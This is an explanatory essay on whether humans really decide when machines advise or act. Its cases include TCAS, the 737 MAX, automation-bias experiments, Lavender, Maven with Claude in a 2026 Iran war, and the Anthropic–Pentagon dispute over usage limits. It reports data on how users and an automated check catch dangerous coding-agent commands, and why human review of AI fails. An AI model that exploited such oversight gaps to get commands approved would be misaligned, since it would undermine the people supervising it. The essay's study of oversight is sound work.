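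### Überlingen and collision advisories

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues spoken "resolution advisories" to avoid a collision. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

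The Swiss air traffic controller on duty was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. The controller didn't know about either advisory and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them children.

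The German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had flown against the advisory and that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the system as a backup to air traffic control. The captain had final authority, but that didn't help him choose between two opposite instructions with about half a minute left. The crew didn't know that the Boeing was descending too, which was the fact he most needed.

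In November 2003 ICAO clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. The captain is still responsible for the result. The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities* quotes the ICAO rule that nothing relieves the pilot in command of the duty to avoid a collision, including by manoeuvres based on these advisories.

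A TCAS advisory therefore takes precedence over the controller's instructions and, in ordinary cases, the captain's own preference. This is justified because the manoeuvre works only if both aircraft do their part, and the captain has final authority over only one of them. A captain who sees lights in the dark and decides that descending looks safer may descend into an aircraft whose crew is correctly following its own advisory. TCAS can be wrong, which is why there is an exception for safety, but a pilot with half a minute to act can rarely know that it is wrong.

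TCAS also shows a limit of classifying systems by what the machine does. Because an advisory is only a suggestion, it would by analogy sit at level 1B, where the person has full authority, but in practice the pilot has very little freedom to reject it. On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, which looks more like level 2A, but this hardly changes who decides.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

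Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance, the kind of safety system the US delegation cited in the UN weapons talks. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard.

The crash-avoidance system waits until roughly the last second and a half in which it can still save the aircraft. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so the designers ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

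In May 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out, and the student survived.

The system is designed so that a conscious pilot can override it, but the student had passed out and couldn't intervene. Under a strict rule that only humans may decide, the system would have needed his approval to act, and he would have died. The pilots' association was talking about AI in civil aviation, not fighters, but the same argument would apply to an airliner whose crew had passed out.

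It helps that the system does just one thing and that almost any pilot would agree to it beforehand. Pilots also know that the system is there, when it will act and how to stop it. In effect they make the decision before take-off, unlike pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to make the plane handle like earlier 737s when the nose was unusually high. In the original design, MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could start again a few seconds after a pilot corrected it. The crew manual didn't explain MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to let it leave the function out, and the FAA had agreed.

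On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times using the switches on his control column. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Under the drone regulators' test, this crew could intervene throughout, because two cockpit switches would have cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The same aircraft had the same fault the evening before, and a different crew used those switches after an extra pilot in the cockpit suggested it. That crew landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed.

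Boeing's defence relied on this kind of response. Pilots already had a memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't, so in Boeing's view they didn't need to know which function was moving it. The previous evening's flight gives this some support. But the procedure described a stabiliser that keeps moving, while MCAS moved it, stopped, and moved it again. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. American investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation had left out these alarms.

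Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. A congressional inquiry found that in an early simulator session, a Boeing test pilot, an expert who knew about the function, had taken more than ten seconds to react and had judged the result catastrophic.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but the engines were still near take-off power, and the plane was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

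Both 737 MAX captains had final authority from take-off to impact, but it helped neither of them much. The first didn't know which system he was working against, and by the time the second had done what the procedure required, he no longer had the time or strength to recover the aircraft. With TCAS and the F-16 system, pilots have less control in the critical seconds, but they know in advance what the machine will do, and it serves a purpose they share. Under a rule that protects only the right to override, the 737 MAX would rank above the F-16 system even while the student was unconscious.

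The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree significantly. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never more strongly than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Crews must also practise dealing with MCAS in a simulator before they fly the plane.

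## Whether the person named as deciding does decide

The captains in both 737 MAX crashes had full authority over their aircraft but little chance to use it. The rules on weapons, lending, cars and aircraft all rely at some point on a person in a similar position, who approves a machine's proposals, supervises it or stands by to take over. Studies mostly find that people perform these roles poorly, though some groups did much better than others.

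### The ironies of automation

Much of this research starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the people who run industrial plants. Designers tried to replace these operators, but left them "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody had worked out how to automate. Mostly the operators had to watch the system and, if it went wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution is.

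Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced by the time the system fails. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies this to people who check the output of language models. There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI for other patients, and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study couldn't rule out other causes.

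Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people can, the person checking those decisions has no reliable way to tell when they are wrong. For example, a bank clerk can notice a missing digit in an applicant's income, but can't recalculate a credit score that depends on the records of many other borrowers.

### Experiments on automation bias

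*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to say whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

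Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

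*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compares them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. The estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent for the rounds in which the AI was wrong, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

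The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when their adviser, AI or human, had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. This difference in testing had little effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task in practice, though adjusting for this didn't remove the gap. The public had also taken the survey three years earlier.

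The reported finding that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds is probably misleading. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Many of the "rejections" would then come from people who didn't change their answer because it was already right. The figures for wrong advice may also understate how persuasive the AI was, since someone who has already made the AI's mistake can't switch to it.

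Cancer screening is a more practical example of review that worked. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which reported its main detection results in 2025, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists without AI or by one or two radiologists using it. The AI scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the decisions. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with nearly the same rate of false alarms, and the AI reduced their reading work by 44 per cent. The trial had no group that relied on the AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

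### Taking back the wheel

The UN rules for automated lane-keeping normally give a driver at least ten seconds to take over from the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the average takeover times from 129 studies of systems at level 2 or above. People took over faster in urgent situations and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes, such as watching a film. Age made no consistent difference.

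Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread, so whatever delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions happen among these outliers. The analysis also measured only how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards, and a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds but steer into the next lane.

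People also took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment. This is a good argument for training drivers, but it suggests that drivers may be slower on the road than in the experiments. A participant's second takeover may come minutes after the first, while the owner of an automated car might go months without one.

### Twenty seconds per target

Armies now use software to suggest targets, as the United States has in its 2026 war with Iran. Some of the most detailed accounts of how people check these suggestions concern Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to a passage of the report reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war didn't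 have to examine why the machine had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

According to +972 Magazine, the officers knew that Lavender misidentified people in about 10 per cent of cases. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) gives The Guardian's figure of 37,000 alleged targets and quotes an officer who felt he had "zero added value as a human". At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate applied to the whole list, around 3,700 names were wrong. Checking that a target is male would catch hardly any of these errors, because it doesn't show whether a man is a militant.

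The army rejects this account. In a 2024 reply to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. A longer statement, IDF (2024, last updated 19 October 2026), says an analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under the army's rules, a person's inclusion in the database can't be the sole basis for targeting them.

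The army's statements mostly describe its procedures, while the officers described what they did. The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is, but both could be accurate about the checks if staff often ignored the procedures. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long its analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected, but neither statement gives these figures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests automation bias and pressure as likely reasons for hurried checks, but cautions that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

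Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders would accept. If so, people did decide, but their most important decision was where to set the confidence threshold for the whole list.

### What users of coding agents approve

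There are better figures for programmers, because a coding agent can record every approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which give the agent direct access to the computer's operating system.

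A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

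Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because its agent is more useful when it can work without interruption, and it published them to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Engineers would probably be more careful on live systems, but they would have to be far more careful to catch even half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

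Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent would do overall, so users can compare it with what they wanted, which is difficult with a single line of code. Some of these rejections are probably a matter of taste, but they show that users read some of what they are asked to approve.

Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had completed 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to intervening when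 something needs correcting, that is, from being in the loop to being on it.

That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone has caught a dangerous action. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

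Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to argue that human oversight can make flawed systems easier to adopt. Suppose a benefits office wants to use software that wrongly cuts off some claimants. The public might reject the software on its own but accept it once the office promises that a caseworker will sign off every decision. If the caseworker has only two minutes per claim, the promise does more to win public acceptance than to correct wrong decisions.

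Green still sees this happening. He commented in the Financial Times that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers increasingly choose a human in the loop as the default safeguard, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

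Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, prove that the oversight works, and submit both the justification and the proof to public review. This could delay software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. The delay would be worthwhile for a system that can cut off someone's income, but harder to justify for one that sorts mail.

The overseer can also suffer when people wrongly hold them responsible despite their limited control over an automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for such cases. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In EPIC's summary of the idea, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects "the integrity of the technological system".

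One of Elish's examples is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane, which fell into the Atlantic. They made serious errors, but after years of flying with reliable automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person convicted over the Tempe crash, is another possible example, though she was also looking away from the road.

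Operators can be at fault, and Anthropic's test suggests a way to tell when blaming them is fair. In the test, 910 of 1,053 professionals approved a dangerous command. An engineer who approves a similar one has therefore behaved like most people in that position, and the approval process is probably the main problem. It is fairer to blame someone for a mistake that few others would have made in the same conditions.

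### How to make review work

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence but attribute it to badly designed jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that policymakers should "regulate the human-in-the-loop system" rather than "carelessly placing a human in the loop". Such rules could cover workload, training, time and information, well beyond the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for.

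The evidence for limiting workload is fairly good, since the testers' refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session. But even at the start they missed five dangerous commands out of six, so shorter sessions wouldn't be enough. Asking people fewer and better questions, such as whether to approve a plan, would probably help more.

Training looks promising, but its effect is harder to assess. The cadets' results are consistent with training helping, as is the finding that people take over a car faster the second time. Time and information also matter. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, when they could see less of the aircraft and so had less basis for disagreeing.

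Independent information may be the most important condition, because without it a reviewer can only guess whether to trust the machine. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output for themselves. The machine's explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding.

In both aircraft experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. Many workplaces show the recommendation first, so automation bias may be stronger there than in the experiments. A bank could copy the experiments by hiding the credit score until the clerk has recorded a view. That would take longer and reduce the savings from using the software, which may be why it isn't standard practice.

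Even well-designed human review gets harder as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners something to find and lets their employer measure how often they find it.

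### Signs that a person decides

The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects, is the easiest thing to measure, but it is not very informative on its own. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and three people review them.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Machine's errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
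| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| Reads carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but one nearly doubles the errors and the other removes more than half of them. A low rate can also be a good sign. If the machine made only two errors in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would override it twice. An override can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

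The reviewer's accuracy when the machine is wrong is much more informative. An organisation can measure this by planting errors, as Anthropic did, provided the errors resemble the machine's real mistakes and nobody acts on them. The organisation also has to measure how often the reviewer overturns correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Time per case is useful mainly for showing that a review can't have been real, since nobody can examine the intelligence on a suspected militant in 20 seconds. A long time proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Better evidence comes from checking whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases and whether their accuracy drops towards the end of a shift.

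The most direct test is to give reviewers similar cases with opposite recommendations. If a clerk follows the software's recommendation both times, approving one loan and refusing a nearly identical one, the software is deciding. If the clerk reaches the same answer both times, the outcome probably depends on the file. The aircraft experiments did something similar by randomly varying whether the advice was right.

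The effort an override takes also matters. If agreeing with the machine takes one click but disagreeing requires a written report, reviewers have a good reason to let through even the errors they notice.

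## Language models that help choose targets

Before an officer approves a strike on a building, software may have found the building, ranked it high on a target list, selected a cruise missile and drafted the plan of attack. Such software is a decision-support system, which ranks, recommends or predicts while a person formally takes the decision. A missile that hits the approved building isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition or the UN text, because the missile didn't select the target. The Pentagon's main decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, has included a language model since late 2024.

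### From sensor report to strike

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven works, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The steps below broadly follow that description for a hypothetical radar station near a coastal town. Klare doesn't separate what the language model does from what the rest of the software does, so the steps where a model might be used are partly a guess based on what such models do well.

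1. A satellite photographs the site and other sensors pick up its signals. Image-recognition software marks a probable radar. A language model could translate intercepted messages and summarise written reports.
2. Maven combines these sources into one picture of the battlefield. A language model could draw an intelligence officer's attention to the site.
3. An officer asks for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, and the software lists them by strategic importance. A language model could interpret the request and write a reason for each ranking.
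4. People check that the site really is a military radar and look for civilians nearby. A language model could draft the file they read.
5. The software identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a munition and a direction of attack. A language model could draft the plan.
6. A commander selects the target and the strike package by clicking on a screen.
7. The missile flies to the coordinates, which requires no language model.
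8. The software reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. A language model could read the reports.

The commander can still refuse at step six, but only from what the earlier steps have left on the screen. Summaries make this a particular problem. If a three-page report mentions in one sentence that families have moved into the barracks beside the radar, and the language model's summary omits it, a commander could read the whole summary carefully and approve the strike without knowing the families are there.

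### How the directive classifies the software

On one literal reading of Directive 3000.09, Maven isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it. On the other, Maven and the missile form a single weapon system, which is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target by clicking. Neither reading requires the senior review for autonomous weapons, but under the second, the software would have to meet the directive's rules on realistic testing, training and understandable controls.

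The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon rank targets that an operator has already selected. Maven goes slightly further by ranking targets before anyone has selected them. The difference probably doesn't matter, since software that shows an officer forty potential targets has to put them in some order.

A small change to step six would matter more. Suppose the software sends the order itself unless the commander objects within sixty seconds. If the software and missile count as one system, that system is an autonomous weapon under human supervision. If the software doesn't count as part of the weapon, the missile is neither semi-autonomous, because no person selected its target, nor autonomous, because it didn't select the target itself.

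A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This establishes who is to blame after a bad strike, but doesn't specify what the software must be able to do before anyone relies on it.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 to sort drone footage. The software company Palantir later expanded it to collect data from many sources and recommend military moves. The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

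The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages about one every minute and a half, but many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds.

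The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it the day before the war began, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Reports differ on what Claude did. Klare writes that the combined system can generate and rank lists of targets. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a syndicated New York Times report, says Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may describe much the same work, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer agrees.

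The US military used Maven to identify targets and plan strikes. It is not publicly known how many of the 13,000 targets the software recommended, how many recommendations officers rejected, or which strikes depended on anything Claude wrote.

It is also unclear whether the software made the strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced it, but that alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, with the war still going on, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list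 of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described the US military's preliminary finding that it had carried out the strike. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

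The best-supported explanation is outdated information. According to Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. Klare reports that American intelligence maps still didn't show the building's civilian use, according to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, Cooper's headquarters.

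AI's part is much less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the internal review. They said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets, some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, and work on target lists that once took hours had taken minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm hadn't assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

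In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. Both accounts could be true, since the error may have been in the records for years before Maven turned it into a recommendation, and the faster process may have left people less time to notice it. None of these reports shows that a language model picked the school.

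In a third account, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because people accepted the software's recommendation but ignored its warnings. Pressure to move quickly would explain both choices.

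The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. Lawmakers believe an outside general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to publish it. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

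David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and nobody has seriously reported otherwise, but a person's approval doesn't show that anyone checked what the building was. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". One such feature could compare old target records with recent images and public websites. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

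### Whether to redefine the weapon

The White House's June order to revise the directive started a debate about whether its definitions should cover such software. In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is in a munition or in software that commands one. They argue that this follows from the directive's logic, because its test is about the human's role, not what the system is made of.

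Bondar and Mande want the US military to own the software that coordinates drones, evaluate it properly and start experimenting with autonomy now. They point to Ukraine, where a single small attack drone can need three to six people and the armed forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month. The coordinating software can matter more than any one drone, and they expect it eventually to make decisions all the way from detection to attack.

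Tan, writing in Just Security the same month, thinks the directive needs an update but not an overhaul. The update would clarify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and establish where newer uses of AI belong. These include what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Tan accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of systems rather than in one weapon, but doesn't propose a new definition for that case.

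Both proposals are hard to apply to an agent that only recommends strikes. If an agent proposes 100 strikes and an officer approves 98, the agent isn't an autonomous weapon under Bondar and Mande's definition, because it can't engage anything until the officer agrees. It might count as one if approval were only a setting that an administrator could switch off, since the definition covers what an agent is capable of.

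Their definition is too narrow to cover the recommending agent, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the directive would cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description includes the agent, whether officers follow its recommendations 98 times or ten. But it is far too broad, because it could also include software that translates intercepted messages or sends fuel to a missile launcher.

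Tan's first change wouldn't affect the agent either, because the officer approves individual targets rather than a loosely defined group. The second would require the Pentagon to put the agent in a category but wouldn't specify which one. The argument for a modest update is that the existing categories work reasonably well for drones and missiles, and would become less useful if every targeting database counted as a weapon.

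Officials have to classify software before anyone uses it, so it would be a mistake to classify the agent by its approval rate. It would be better to regulate any software that nominates targets, whether or not it counts as autonomous. The EU already treats civilian credit scoring this way, whoever makes the final decision. A rule for targeting could require a date on every record, block recommendations based on old intelligence until someone re-verifies it, and require exercises that test reviewers with deliberately wrong targets.

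This would take time, and militaries buy the software to save time. But it would cover a case like Minab even though a person approved the strike. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What "fully autonomous" meant in the contract talks

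The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about the same definitions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's terms for military users, which allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce its terms technically.

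In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and thinks fully autonomous ones might one day be too, but he writes that current AI isn't reliable enough for them.

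Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military didn't want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fortune, 2026). The phrases cover different systems, even though his statement sounds like agreement.

| Definition | Ship's gun that fires by itself while the crew can stop it | Munition that hunts any tank and can't be recalled | Software that recommends strikes for approval |
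|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous, or not covered |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Probably not fully autonomous | Fully autonomous, if launching it doesn't count as being in the loop | Not fully autonomous |
| Parnell, February 2026 | Has human involvement | Depends on whether launching it counts as involvement | Has human involvement |
| Bondar and Mande | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous, unless it could also order the strike |

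Even if the Pentagon didn't want such weapons, it had a reason to reject the limit, because it didn't want a supplier to have the power to impose one. The directive prohibits no type of weapon, and the department can rewrite it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the limits on Claude would have changed whenever the department changed its policy. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon couldn't change alone.

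The problem got worse in early December, when Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, posed a hypothetical question. He asked whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. In a later court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. By his account, an Anthropic employee would have been in the loop during an attack, which is a strong reason to reject the arrangement.

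Michael also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, writing that "there is no distinction in our world" (The Next Web, 2026). He had a point, since the same weapon can often be used for both, but a contract could have distinguished defensive from offensive uses. His department's directive does so by exempting some supervised weapons from senior review when they defend ships or bases.

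The government's broader argument was about authority over military operations. In a 27 February post reproduced in the court order, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them and insisted on access for every lawful purpose. In his memorandum justifying the action against the company, Michael also objected to terms that restricted the department beyond what the law requires. In a public statement released the day before Hegseth's post, Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In a January email, he wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail.

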